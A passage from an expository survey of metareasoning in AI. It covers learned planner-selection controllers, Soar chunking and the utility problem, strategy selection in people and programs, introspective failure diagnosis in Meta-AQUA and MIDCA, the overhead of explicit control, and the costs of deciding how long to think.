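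On four larger problems, including two video games, the combined program matched or beat the two earlier algorithms that O'Ceallaigh and Ruml considered the state of the art. A* was still hard to beat on a map from the game *Dragon Age*, where distance estimates were quite accurate. O'Ceallaigh and Ruml were surprised that the method worked so well, because its bell curves were a "remarkably poor" description of how the estimates actually changed.

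Deadlines sometimes force an agent to begin before it has a complete plan. In an example from *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023), an agent has to catch a flight, and working out any of its possible plans in full would take seven minutes, which is too long to wait. Its only chance is to start acting, for instance by boarding a train, and work out the rest on the way. But it cannot easily undo that step. If the planner then fails to find a connection that reaches the airport in time, the agent misses its flight, even if another plan would have worked. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (2024) added the option of acting early to an existing planner that had to finish planning before the agent could start. The new version did better whenever time was tight.

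### Choosing a planner again and again

An agent can also respond to change by switching to a different planner. Kherrour first tried choosing one pathfinding algorithm before each trip, as in Rice's framework. She ran six algorithms on 800 problems from 32 maps and trained classifiers on features such as map size, obstacle density and distance to the goal. The best classifier for speed predicted the fastest algorithm correctly 78% of the time. Several algorithms often tied for the shortest path, and the best classifier for path length predicted exactly the right set 52% of the time. Problems from the same map could appear in both the training and test data, so these results may not hold for new maps.

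Because the classifiers could not revise a choice during a trip, Kherrour then built a BDI agent that chooses a planner every time it needs a new plan, including when an obstacle has invalidated the old one. The agent crosses a grid of 10 × 40 cells with up to 130 moving obstacles. Its four planners are versions of one algorithm, RTAA* (Real-Time Adaptive A*), with lookaheads of 4, 8, 32 and 128. A longer lookahead usually gives a better path but takes more computation. The agent's goal stays the same, and the controller decides only which planner to use:

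- The *state* consists of 1,614 numbers. Of these, 1,600 describe the last three views of the grid and the planned path. The other 14 give the current and previous planners, the positions of the agent and the goal, the obstacle density, and how much of the path is still valid.
- The *actions* are the four planners.
- The *reward* is 50 for reaching the goal and −50 for failing. The agent loses 5 points each time it calls a planner, 10 if the planner finds no path, 2 for each blocked move and 0.01 for each position the planner examines. It gains small bonuses for using the full lookahead and for carrying out more of each plan.

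The controller is a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns to estimate the total future reward of each choice. After about 5 million training steps, Kherrour tested it on 10,000 new episodes.

| Method | Episodes that reached the goal | Average reward | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | 99.43% | −14.50 | 2.34 ms |
| Lookahead 128 | 99.26% | −61.94 | 1.46 ms |
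| Lookahead 32 | 99.00% | −28.74 | 1.07 ms |
| Lookahead 8 | 95.33% | −90.12 | 0.65 ms |
| Lookahead 4 | 88.83% | −166.40 | 0.48 ms |

The controller's success rate is more than ten percentage points higher than the weakest planner's, but it reached the goal in only 17 more episodes out of 10,000 than the strongest planner. That gap could plausibly be due to chance. The times are not directly comparable, because the controller's time includes preparing its input and running the neural network, while the others cover only planning.

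The difference in reward is more convincing. Kherrour emphasises that the controller's average penalty was about a quarter of lookahead 128's. But lookahead 32 had the best reward of the fixed planners, and the controller's penalty was about half of lookahead 32's. The controller also had an advantage because it was trained on this reward. Kherrour chose the reward's weights by hand and did not test them systematically.

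It is also unclear whether the agent needed a learned controller. The network mostly used lookaheads of 128 and 32 when obstacles covered 2–7% of the grid, used 32 most often between 7% and 18%, and used 8 most often above 23%. A designer could write that pattern as a short rule based on obstacle density alone. Kherrour did not compare the network with such a rule, so the results show only that it did better than never switching. They also come from a single training run, on one size of grid, with one family of planners. Kherrour designed the architecture for other tasks too, such as scheduling, but tested it only on pathfinding.

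### Choosing where to think

Budd and colleagues compared their controller, which switches a robot between planning and acting, with stronger alternatives. It is also a deep Q-network, and they tested it in simulation against three other methods:

- The first alternates between planning and acting in a fixed ratio. Budd and colleagues tried several ratios and reported the best.
- Another is Lin and colleagues' method.
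- The last is an earlier learned controller that can plan only at the start.

They trained the learned controllers on 10,000 randomly generated problems, tested every method on 1,000 others, and repeated the training five times. They measured each method's *excess cost*, which is how far its total cost exceeded that of an optimal policy that needed no planning time.

In the radioactive site, pausing to plan adds to the robot's exposure, and its moves fail more often where radiation is high. Lin and colleagues' method had 2.4 times the excess cost of the new controller, and the controller that planned only at the start had 2.9 times. In one run, the new controller planned for four intervals at the start, moved to an area of low radiation and planned for longer there. It then planned only once more on a path of 80 steps. Lin and colleagues' method can account for the radiation where the robot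 is standing, but not for the chance to plan more safely a few steps later.

The other test was a racetrack with two finish lines. An obstacle might block the nearer one, and the robot could find out only by getting there. The best strategy was therefore to plan a simple route to the nearer line and work out the longer route only if the nearer line was blocked. Excess cost was 37% higher with Lin and colleagues' method than with the new controller, 30% higher with planning only at the start, and 51% higher with the best fixed ratio.

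Two of the three alternatives adapt to the problem, so these gains do not come only from weak fixed baselines. Training doesn't explain them either, because the controller that planned only at the start was also trained. When Budd and colleagues removed the new controller's ability to adjust the planner's settings, its excess cost rose by 18% on the racetrack but hardly changed in the radioactive site. Most of the advantage in the radioactive site must therefore have come from choosing when and where to plan. However, they designed both tests to reward this choice, so the gains would probably be smaller where the cost of planning is the same everywhere and nothing new turns up on the way. Lin and colleagues' method needs no training problems, which makes it easier to use in an unfamiliar setting.

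The new controller cannot send the robot to a better place to plan. It can only choose between planning where the robot is and following the planner's next step. A shielded room just off the route might be the ideal place to plan, but the planner looks only for an efficient way to the goal and would not send the robot there. Budd and colleagues suggest integrating the controller more closely with the planner, but the controller would then not work with every planner a developer might choose.

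## Learning better strategies from experience

Kherrour and Budd and colleagues trained their controllers in advance on practice problems. A system can also learn from its ordinary work, so that solving one problem changes how it approaches the next. It can store decisions and reuse them, learn how well each strategy does on different kinds of problem, or examine its reasoning after a failure and correct the knowledge that caused the failure.

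### Storing the answer to an impasse

Soar, a cognitive architecture that John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s, stores decisions. Its knowledge consists of if-then rules, and in each cycle every rule that matches the current situation fires. Some rules propose *operators*, the steps Soar could take next, and others add preferences, such as "A is better than B". A fixed procedure then uses the preferences to pick an operator. If they do not settle the choice, Soar reaches an *impasse* and opens a subgoal to resolve it, much as the crisis-management systems did. In a *tie* impasse, several operators are acceptable and the preferences do not favor any one of them.

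Suppose the delivery robot runs on Soar. It has to cross a river at rush hour, carrying a red parcel, with its battery at 80%.

1. Rules propose two operators, taking the bridge and taking the tunnel. No rule prefers either, so there is a tie.
2. Soar opens a subgoal to choose between them, and in that subgoal it tries to evaluate each one.
3. No rule states how good the tunnel is, so the evaluation reaches an impasse of its own. In a further subgoal, Soar imagines taking the tunnel and works out from its traffic rules that the crossing would take 12 minutes. It does the same for the bridge and gets 20.
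4. Soar adds a preference for the tunnel to the original situation. This breaks the tie, and the subgoals disappear.
5. Soar traces back through the rules that fired, to find the facts in the original situation on which the preference depended. These are the destination across the river, the rush hour and the two proposed operators.
6. It stores a new rule, called a *chunk*. If the destination is across the river, it is rush hour, and the bridge and the tunnel are both proposed, then the tunnel is better.

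The chunk does not include the parcel's colour or the battery, because nothing in the subgoals used them. It will therefore also apply to a blue parcel on another day, firing in step 1 along with the ordinary rules, so that no tie arises. Soar generates its own rules in this way, whereas a person had to write each of TEIRESIAS's meta-rules.

Chunking preserves mistakes as well. If the traffic rules left out the queue at the tunnel's toll booth, the chunk will send the robot into that queue every rush hour. Soar will not reconsider the choice unless something else prompts it to, because the impasse that triggered the original deliberation no longer occurs.

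### When stored rules cost more than they save

A stored rule takes time even when it does not apply, because the system has to keep comparing its conditions with the current situation. Steven Minton studied this cost in the late 1980s with PRODIGY, a planner that learned control rules by explaining why its earlier choices had succeeded or failed. He called it the *utility problem* and measured the worth of a rule like this:

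> utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of matching it

Suppose a rule saves two seconds of search when it applies, and checking whether it applies takes 0.03 seconds. If it applies in 5% of the decisions where PRODIGY checks it, it saves 0.07 seconds per decision on average. If it applies in only 1%, it adds 0.01 seconds per decision, even though it is always correct when it applies.

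PRODIGY simplified the conditions of each new rule so that matching took less time. It used the example that had produced the rule to estimate how much time the rule would save, and rejected the rule if the estimate was too low. It then measured matching time during later problems and discarded rules that took longer to match than they saved. Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling a machine shop. In all three, it solved problems faster with the rules it had kept than with no learned rules.

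Soar did not filter its chunks in this way. Milind Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990) found that chunking could reduce the number of steps Soar took and still make the total running time much longer, because a few *expensive chunks* each took a great deal of work to match. For example, a chunk about a route through a street grid might have ten conditions, each requiring only that the next junction be connected to the last. With four streets at every junction, the matcher may have to consider 4¹⁰ partial routes, or about a million, to find out whether the chunk applies.

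Tambe and colleagues addressed this problem by restricting how rules could describe the world, so that each attribute of an object has only one value. A junction can then have one northern neighbour and one eastern neighbour, but not four "connected" ones. Matching a ten-step route now takes about ten checks. However, the rules are less general, since a rule for going north twice and then east doesn't apply to a route that goes east first. Soar may therefore need many chunks that are quick to match to cover the same cases as one slow chunk.

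Enough rules might slow a system down even if each one takes little computation. In 1993 Robert Doorenbos described a Soar program that had learned 113,938 rules. The standard matching algorithms performed poorly with so many rules, partly because each change in the situation affected more and more of them. With an improved algorithm, two programs learned over 100,000 rules each without slowing down significantly. A system can therefore learn many rules without running into the utility problem, but whether it does depends on details of matching that the designer of the learning method may never consider.

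### Estimating what each strategy will achieve

A chunk records which option was better in one kind of situation, but not by how much. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, proposed that a system should learn to predict how well each strategy will do and how long it will take. It then runs the strategy with the highest value:

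> value = expected score − *c* × expected running time

The score can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a measure of quality, and *c* is the penalty for each unit of time. This is a simplified value of computation. Each strategy runs to the end and produces a complete answer, so the system chooses once among a few strategies instead of planning a long sequence of computations.

Suppose a student can answer an arithmetic question by estimating, which takes two seconds and is right 70% of the time, or by written calculation, which takes 12 seconds and is right 95% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and each second used subtracts 0.01, estimating earns 0.68 on average and calculating earns 0.83, so the student should calculate. If the test is nearly over and each second subtracts 0.05, estimating earns 0.60 and calculating only 0.35, so the student should estimate.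 A student who had learned the accuracy and time of each method separately could switch as soon as the time pressure changed, while one who had learned only a single overall value for each method would have to learn those values again.

SATzilla also predicted running times from features of a problem, and Lieder and colleagues' model adds a prediction of the score. The system makes both predictions with statistical models that it fits to its past results. For running times, the model can use the features, their logarithms, and squares and products of these, because an algorithm's running time often grows in these ways. A statistical test then selects which terms to keep.

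Lieder and colleagues tested the method on choosing an algorithm to sort a list. It used the list's length and an estimate of its disorder, based on how many items are larger than the next item. Disorder matters because some algorithms, such as insertion sort, are fast on lists that are nearly in order, while others, such as quicksort, gain nothing from existing order. They trained the method on 1,875 lists to choose among five algorithms. The table shows how often the method and a decision tree that H. Guo developed in 2003 each picked the fastest algorithm.

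| Test lists | Lieder and colleagues | Guo's decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| 95% random, 5% nearly sorted | 99.78% | 98.5% |
| Nearly sorted | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Reversed | 83.37% | 77.0% |
| Random | 99.99% | 85.3% |

The largest gain, on random lists, is hard to interpret. Guo's tree was right on only 85.3% of random lists, which should have limited it to about 86% on a set that was 95% random, but it scored 98.5% on such a set. Guo's figures come from the original thesis, so its lists may have differed from those in the new tests. The new method also had more information to learn from, because its training data included the running time of every algorithm, not just which was fastest.

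The other comparison was with a method by Michail Lagoudakis and colleagues, which considers only a list's length but can choose again for each part when an algorithm splits the list. When Lieder and colleagues ran this method on their own computer, it took 102.5 seconds to sort 21 sets of lists, while their own method took 28 seconds. Limited to the same three algorithms as Lagoudakis's method, theirs took 47.9 seconds, which was still about twice as fast. So a good part of the advantage came from having more algorithms to choose from.

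A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that sorting was a poor choice of test. The model is meant to weigh accuracy against time, but conventional sorting algorithms always sort correctly and differ only in speed. The objection is fair, because the results show that the method can predict running times but do not test the trade-off.

### How people choose between strategies

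Lieder and colleagues chose sorting partly because people can do it too. They wanted to know whether people select strategies in the way the model does, and compared it with three psychological theories:

- *RELACS* assumes that people learn the average reward of each strategy.
- *SSL* assumes that they add up the rewards each strategy has brought so far.
- *SCADS* assumes that they learn how well a strategy does overall and how well it does on particular types of problem, and multiply the two.

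Under RELACS and SSL, a person has one number for each strategy and cannot adapt the choice to the particular problem. Lieder and colleagues first simulated each theory with three definitions of reward, which made nine models, and had them choose among seven sorting algorithms. None of the nine exceeded 30% of the highest possible sorting speed, while Lieder and colleagues' own model reached 88%, counting the time it spent choosing.

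They then taught 100 people recruited online to sort numbers with two step-by-step procedures. *Cocktail sort* sweeps back and forth along the list, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. *Merge sort* combines short sorted lists into longer ones. Earlier trials had shown that each comparison took people nearly six times as long in merge sort as in cocktail sort, but merge sort needs far fewer comparisons when a list is long and badly out of order. After practising on 11 lists, the participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to sort one of these lists with the method they had chosen for it.

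| Kind of list (six of each) | Faster method | Average number of lists for which people chose merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Long, nearly reversed | Merge sort | 4.9 |
| Long, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 1.8 |
| Short, nearly sorted | Cocktail sort | 1.6 |

83% of the participants chose merge sort more often when it was faster than when it was not. Lieder and colleagues' model had predicted this pattern for more than 70%, and the rival models predicted no better than chance. Cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, so RELACS and SSL wrongly predicted that people would favour it on every list. SCADS failed because practice with the two methods was slightly unbalanced and because it could not capture how length and disorder combine.

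The experiment is good evidence that people take the features of a problem into account, but weaker evidence that they do so by predicting times and scores. Someone might choose just as well by remembering a similar practice list and which method had been quicker on it, much as ZeroFolio picks solvers. Lieder and colleagues left a comparison with such a theory for later. People also did somewhat better than the model, perhaps because they noticed that a list was nearly reversed, which the model's features did not capture directly, or because they imagined carrying out each method on the list.

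Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths extended the theory in 2017 to decision-making and mental arithmetic, where faster strategies are often less accurate, so this work answers part of the reviewer's objection. They reported that the model accounted for earlier findings on how people's strategies vary with the task and develop over time, and that four new experiments confirmed predictions that distinguish it from rival models. Oh and Gobet describe this version as a *contextual bandit*, a bandit problem in which the gambler sees some information about the situation before each pull. Hay and colleagues' objection to treating simulations as bandit problems does not apply here, because each strategy runs on a real problem. A bad choice therefore does real harm, and the learner has to balance trying out a strategy against using the one that has worked best.

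### Explaining one's own mistakes

A learner that only scores its strategies will gradually stop using one that fails, without finding out why. The cause may be a false belief that would make other strategies fail too. Meta-AQUA, the story-understanding program that keeps a trace of its own decisions, looks for the cause. *Introspective multistrategy learning* (Cox and Ram, 1999) describes how Meta-AQUA explains a failure, sets learning goals, and plans a sequence of learning algorithms to reach them.

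Meta-AQUA detects a failure by comparing its expectations with what happened. It may have expected the wrong thing or an event that never happened, lacked an explanation it needed, or made no prediction when it should have. A success also counts as a failure if the program had predicted that it would not succeed. The cause can lie in its knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input, any of which may be wrong, missing, or present in memory but not retrieved. Different causes need different repairs. If the right explanation was in memory but the program could not retrieve it, relearning it would not help, and the program should change how it indexes the explanation.

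In one story that Meta-AQUA reads, a police dog barks at a vase. The program starts with the rule that dogs bark only at living things, and only when threatened, so its tentative explanation is that the vase somehow threatened the dog. An officer then takes marijuana from the vase, and the story ends by stating that the dog barks when it detects the drug. The program stops reading and examines its own reasoning.

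Meta-AQUA first searches a library of typical failures for one that fits its trace. In the best match, a reasoner applies a familiar explanation to an unfamiliar situation, and a different explanation turns out to be right. The same pattern would fit a program whose only explanation for hitting was an intent to hurt, and which inferred that a girl playing baseball wanted to hurt the ball. From this match Meta-AQUA derives two learning goals. The first is to reconcile its definition of barking with a dog that barked at a vase. The second is to distinguish the two explanations so that it will recall each in the right circumstances. Because it has only this one dog as an example of the new explanation, the second goal leads to a further goal of generalizing that explanation.

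### Why the order of learning matters

Learning algorithms can interfere with each other, depending on the order in which they run. Suppose one algorithm deletes every memory with a confidence of 0.3 or less, and another adds 0.2 to the confidence of each memory that has just proved useful. A useful memory at 0.3 rises to 0.5 and survives if the strengthening algorithm runs first, but not if the deletion algorithm does.

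Meta-AQUA therefore treats learning as a planning problem. It describes each algorithm in terms of what must be true before it runs and what it changes, and gives these descriptions to Nonlin, an ordinary planner of the kind that works out how to stack blocks. To build a tower with A on B and B on C, such a planner has to move B before it covers B with A. In the same way, an algorithm that files an explanation marks the concepts it used as no longer free to change, so the planner has to schedule any changes to those concepts earlier. For the barking dog, it produced this plan:

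1. Widen the definition of barking, so that dogs can bark at objects.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs that detect contraband in containers.
3. File the general explanation in memory.
4. Refile both explanations together, so that barking at a living thing brings the threat to mind and barking at a container brings contraband to mind.

If Meta-AQUA widened the definition last, it would have filed the explanations under an outdated definition. Step 4 has to handle both explanations at once, because refiling each separately would not guarantee that the program recalls them in different situations. The disadvantage of this order is that generalising first would have given step 1 a broader example to learn from, since a rule about dogs and containers covers more cases than an example with one dog and one vase. The program cannot have both benefits, because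 generalising relies on the definition that step 1 changes.

After carrying out this plan, Meta-AQUA read a story in which a police dog barked at a refrigerator. It detected no anomaly and predicted that the police would find contraband inside.

Cox and Ram tested Meta-AQUA on stories from a generator that could produce endless variations on a few characters and their problems. The program did significantly better when it set explicit learning goals than when it ran without them. When its learning algorithms ran in an arbitrary order, it could do worse than with no learning at all, which means that adding a useful learning algorithm can make a system worse.

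However, the stories made diagnosis easier by giving Meta-AQUA clearer feedback than most agents get. The generator supplied the correct explanation of each event, as in the last lines of the story about the dog, so the program always found out when it had been wrong and what the right answer was. The program also never checked whether a repair had worked. Cox and Ram's design included a final step for this, but they did not implement it.

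### MIDCA: expectations about thinking

Later work extended the same method of diagnosis from reading stories to acting in a world. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) describes MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture. One cycle perceives the world, interprets it, checks progress, chooses goals, plans and acts. After each of these phases, a second cycle of the same form runs in full, operating on the first cycle instead of the world.

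The second cycle compares the first with *metacognitive expectations*. Each of these states what should be in memory before a mental process and what should be there after it:

> (a goal, Plan, a plan)
>
> (a discrepancy, Explain, an explanation)

If the agent had a goal and ran its planner, but no plan is in memory, something went wrong in its thinking, whatever is happening in the world. The second cycle then looks for the cause and sets a goal to correct it. It can change the reasoning method, for example by switching to another kind of planner. It can also change the agent's goals, perhaps to easier ones that serve the same purpose, or set a goal to learn something.

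In the main example, an agent tends a garden and must protect native plants and remove invasive ones. It does not know that herbicide also kills plants next to the one it sprays. After it sprays an invasive plant, a native plant nearby dies, which violates an ordinary expectation about the world. The agent tries to explain the death and cannot, which violates the second metacognitive expectation. MIDCA then searches a library of failure patterns, as Meta-AQUA did, and sets a goal to learn what is missing from its knowledge of spraying.

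Cox and colleagues note that if the agent had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it would have had an explanation, and no metacognitive failure would have occurred. That is reasonable if the other gardener was to blame, but the expectation requires only an explanation, not a correct one. An agent that wrongly blamed a passing gardener would have no reason to examine its knowledge of spraying, and would go on killing native plants. Meta-AQUA avoided this problem because its stories included information that corrected its mistakes.

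MIDCA can also look ahead. If the agent has suspended some goals, for example because it lacks the resources for them, the second cycle infers that planning would fail and may pass a goal to another agent. Cox and colleagues found that backward-looking metacognition improved the agent's performance in a simple version of the plant-protection task. This extends Meta-AQUA's result to an agent that acts on what it has learned, though again in a small world that its developers designed.

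### Comparing architectures that remember their reasoning

Meta-AQUA and MIDCA belong to a larger family of architectures that record their own reasoning and use the record later. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 36 of them. Some store a full trace of events and decisions, while others store only numerical signals, such as a level of arousal. They use these records to diagnose errors, repair themselves, choose what to learn or explain their decisions to people. The review excludes architectures whose meta-level monitors only their present state.

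Nolte and colleagues found promising results for adaptability, explaining decisions and overall performance, but no shared standards or benchmarks for comparing them. Many developers took their ideas directly from human psychology rather than from earlier architectures, so they repeatedly reinvented the same techniques under different names. Researchers had also paid more attention to the algorithms than to the records, which were often closely tied to one agent.

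This limits what anyone can claim for such systems. Cox and Ram showed that learning goals helped Meta-AQUA with the stories they used, because it did worse when they removed the goals. Their comparison cannot show whether Meta-AQUA learns better than another architecture, or than a simple program that only keeps scores for each strategy. Researchers in algorithm selection can answer such questions because they run their selectors on the same instances, but Nolte and colleagues' architectures have no common set of failures to diagnose. A useful set would include failures with misleading explanations, like the passing gardener, and researchers would also need to count the time each system spends examining itself.

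## The cost of control and the limits of a bounded agent

A system that directs its own reasoning uses time it could have spent on the problem. Van Harmelen measured this loss for programs that interpret explicit control rules as they run. Ordinary Prolog has its search procedure built in. A *same-language interpreter* spells out that procedure as Prolog rules and applies it to another Prolog program. A *two-language interpreter* does this for a program in a separate language, so it must track that program's variables itself. All three used the same search procedure to reverse a list of 30 items. The table shows how many inferences they made per second.

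| Control | Edinburgh Prolog | Quintus Prolog | BIMProlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | 7,500 | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Same-language interpreter | 311 | 850 | 326 |
| Two-language interpreter | 0.7 | 2 | 1.6 |

The columns come from different computers, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Reversing the list takes 496 inferences. At the Quintus speeds, that is a fortieth of a second with built-in control, 0.6 seconds with the same-language interpreter and about four minutes with the two-language one. The same-language interpreter was 24 times slower than built-in control, and the two-language interpreter was 425 times slower again. (The thesis at one point calls this last gap four orders of magnitude, which fits the gap between the two-language interpreter and built-in control.)

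The two-language interpreter is so slow because it matches, renames and substitutes variables in explicit steps, while the same-language interpreter relies on Prolog to do this. The two-language interpreter also has to look up values in a record that grows with the computation, so it slows down further on longer lists. This result was awkward for van Harmelen, who preferred an architecture in which the meta-level does all the inference in a language of its own.

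These figures include the overhead of explicit control but none of its benefit. Van Harmelen made all three systems search in the same way, so the interpreters could not save work by using a better search procedure, which a programmer could have given them. His two-language interpreter was also an extreme case because even its most basic operations were written as rules. He estimated that with those operations built in, and each counted as one inference, the interpreter would need about 12 inferences for every one in the original program. He warned that the true overhead would be higher because the basic operations take longer as a proof grows.

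Better control has to remove many inferences before it saves time overall. At the Quintus speeds, the same-language interpreter would have to avoid about 96% of them just to match the speed of running the program directly. Van Harmelen cites two studies from 1988 that tried this. Owen wrote special interpreters for a program about the structure of proteins. The best one reused intermediate results and cut the number of inferences by a factor of more than 300, but it ran only twice as fast. Lowe tried Owen's interpreters on descriptions of electronic circuits, and only one did better than ordinary Prolog, on only one kind of circuit. On that circuit, which adds binary numbers, the interpreter made the work grow linearly with the number of digits instead of exponentially. A saving of that kind will outweigh even a large overhead once the problem is big enough.

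The overhead is so damaging here because it slows every inference the interpreters make. A meta-level that acts less often can be much slower and still be practical. For example, SATzilla took about three seconds to measure the features of a random formula, but it did this only once, before a run that could last 20 minutes.

### Compiling control rules

Compilation can remove much of the overhead while letting programmers keep their explicit rules. Genesereth's group did this partly by hand for DART. *Partial evaluation* does it automatically, by carrying out in advance every step of a program that does not depend on input that has not yet arrived. An interpreter normally takes a set of rules and a question. If the rules are available beforehand, the partial evaluator can carry out the steps that depend only on them and produce a faster program that needs only the question.

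In van Harmelen's small example, two conclusions took 18 and 41 inferences through the interpreter. After partial evaluation they took one each, because the new program already contained them as facts. The method can also make general control knowledge specific. In an example from Clancey, a general rule puts rules with likely conditions before rules with unlikely ones. If the system also has a list of which conditions are likely, partial evaluation can reduce the general rule and the list to an instruction to use one particular rule before another, which the program follows without reasoning about the strategy.

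Compilation works only for information available in advance. If someone adds a rule during a run, the compiled program is out of date. A developer can reduce this problem by compiling only the general knowledge and leaving out the facts of each case, or by compiling only the rules of inference, but the program then gains less speed. Strategies that depend on the current problem, or on how the work is going, are difficult to compile. Van Harmelen observed that strategies that depend on neither tend to be weak and general. Compilation therefore helps least with the kind of control that BB1 provided, where each result could change the plan.

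The partial evaluator also has to decide when to stop, because working through the steps of a recursive program in advance may go on forever. No stopping rule can be right for every program, since such a rule would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. In van Harmelen's example, a stricter stopping rule made partial evaluation over 100 times faster but left more work for the resulting program. A system that moves its control into a compiler therefore still has to decide how much computation the compiler should use.

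### Dividing time between control and execution

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, treated the time spent on control as a quantity to optimise. Their simplest model has a solver whose answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly. After *t* seconds the answer is worth 1 − e^(−*kt*), where a higher *k* means faster progress. Each second of delay costs *c*, and working out when to stop takes a fixed time *m*. The net value is:

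> *u*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*kt*) − *c*(*t* + *m*)

The agent should stop when another moment of computation adds exactly as much value as it costs. The rate of improvement is *k*e^(−*kt*), so:

> *k*e^(−*kt*) = *c*, which gives *t* = −ln(*c*/*k*)/*k*

Horvitz and Breese give results for *k* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.01 seconds. If delay costs 0.04 per second, the best stopping time is −ln(0.4)/0.1, or 9.16 seconds. The answer is then worth 0.6 and the delay costs 0.37, for a net value of 0.23. If the cost of delay doubles to 0.08 per second, the best stopping time falls to −ln(0.8)/0.1, or 2.23 seconds. The answer is then worth 0.2 and the delay costs 0.18, for a net value of 0.02. These calculations confirm their figures. If delay costs 0.1 per second or more, the agent should act at once, because any time spent thinking would lower the net value.

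An agent that still thought for 9.16 seconds after the penalty for delay had doubled would end up with −0.13, which is worse than not thinking at all. But the agent has less time to calculate a new stopping time when the penalty is higher. At a penalty of 0.08, it would do better to act immediately if the calculation takes more than about 0.27 seconds. At 0.04, it could spend up to 5.8 seconds on the calculation.

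A meta-level can do more than choose when to stop. It can also make the solver faster, for instance by reformulating the problem. In another of Horvitz and Breese's models, the agent spends *p* seconds on such planning, which raises the solver's speed from *k* to *k* + *lp*. The agent wants an answer worth a fraction *f* of the full value as soon as possible. Its total time, apart from *m*, is:

> *p* − ln(1 − *f*)/(*k* + *lp*)

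The total time is smallest when (*k* + *lp*)² = −*l* ln(1 − *f*). Suppose the solver's initial speed *k* is 0.1, each second of planning adds another 0.1, and the agent wants 90% of the full value. Without planning, the solver takes 23 seconds. The best plan takes 3.8 seconds and cuts the solver's time to 4.8, for a total of 8.6. The meta-level then uses 44% of the total time, and giving it less would make the total longer, so a small overhead is not always a sign of good control. But if each second of planning added less than about 0.0043 to the speed, the agent should not plan at all.

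Both models assume that the agent knows how fast the solver improves and how much planning helps. Horvitz and Breese left measuring these quantities to other work. Their paper shows how to divide the time once an agent has good estimates, but getting those estimates may be harder than dividing the time.

Farquhar (2004), in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning*, compared the benefits of improving different parts of an agent that alternates between brief searches and actions. He argued that complex decision procedures must improve the agent's actions enough to justify the computation they add. On sliding-tile puzzles and grid problems, the largest gains came from a better way of choosing an action from the search results, while better choices of where to search next and when to stop brought smaller gains. A developer with limited time might therefore do better to improve the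 object level before adding a sophisticated meta-level.

### What controls the controller?

Horvitz and Breese's agent uses a formula to decide how long to plan, but calculating the formula also takes time. The agent could first reason about whether that calculation is worthwhile, then about whether this reasoning is worthwhile, and so on. If it had to do this before every computation, it could never start, which is the regress that Lin and colleagues ran into.

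A system can have an unlimited number of levels without doing an unlimited amount of work. 3-LISP, a programming language that Brian Cantwell Smith designed, lets a running program pass some of its own code to the interpreter that runs it, and so change how it runs. The interpreter is itself a 3-LISP program, so another copy of the interpreter runs it, a third copy runs the second, and so on forever. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) explained how an ordinary computer can implement this endless series of interpreters. Almost all the levels only ever process the interpreter's standard code, and des Rivières called these levels "boring". The computer can build in their behaviour and run only the others.

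In an ordinary program, only the lowest interpreter has anything unusual to process, so the computer needs no extra levels. If the program changes how that interpreter works, the computer has to run one interpreter explicitly and build in the next. The computer can start with no extra levels, then add one and start again whenever the program does something the built-in interpreter can't handle. This works for any program that needs a finite number of levels. A program that needed infinitely many would never finish, like an ordinary program that calls itself forever.

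Each explicit level slows the program down. With the factor of 24 that van Harmelen measured for Quintus Prolog, two levels would make it 576 times slower. The computer should therefore drop a level as soon as that level becomes boring again. Des Rivières pointed out that this can be unsafe, because a program could plant a "time bomb" in a higher level, a change that has no effect until later. Des Rivières and Smith (1984) described an efficient implementation of 3-LISP that moves up and down the tower as needed.

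3-LISP shows that a system can allow reasoning about reasoning at any level without devoting computation to unused levels. But each level of its tower only runs the level below and does not judge whether that computation is worth the resources it uses. An agent that has to make that judgment still needs another way to decide at which level to stop.

Horvitz and Breese end the regress by making the top level's work small and fixed. This is the purpose of *m* in their equations. The agent doesn't have to decide how long to spend on the formula, because the formula always takes the same short time. Similarly, in earlier systems, Davis's program stopped at the first level with no rules, and Stefik wanted the top layer to contain only trivial knowledge.

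Designers can also do the time-consuming reasoning before the agent starts work, as with Hansen and Zilberstein's stopping table. This moves the regress to the designers, who have to decide how long to spend on the table. But delay usually matters less before the agent starts work than during it, and the results can be used many times. If an hour of computation in advance saves the agent a tenth of a second per decision, the hour is recovered after 36,000 decisions.

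A top level that uses a fixed formula or table will sometimes be wrong, and there is no higher level to detect its errors. Adding another level would not remove this weakness, because the new level would also take time and could also be wrong.

### Why optimal control is hard to compute

Even a top level with plenty of time may be unable to find the best way to control the level below. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that three decisions most meta-levels face in some form are *NP-hard*. A method that quickly solved every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve the travelling salesman problem and many other famous problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

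One decision is how to divide time among several problems. In Conitzer and Sandholm's example, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve its delivery routes in three cities. It knows exactly how much money each hour of computation would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4. One extra hour changes the entire allocation because the program for the third city must run for a long time before it finds a better route.

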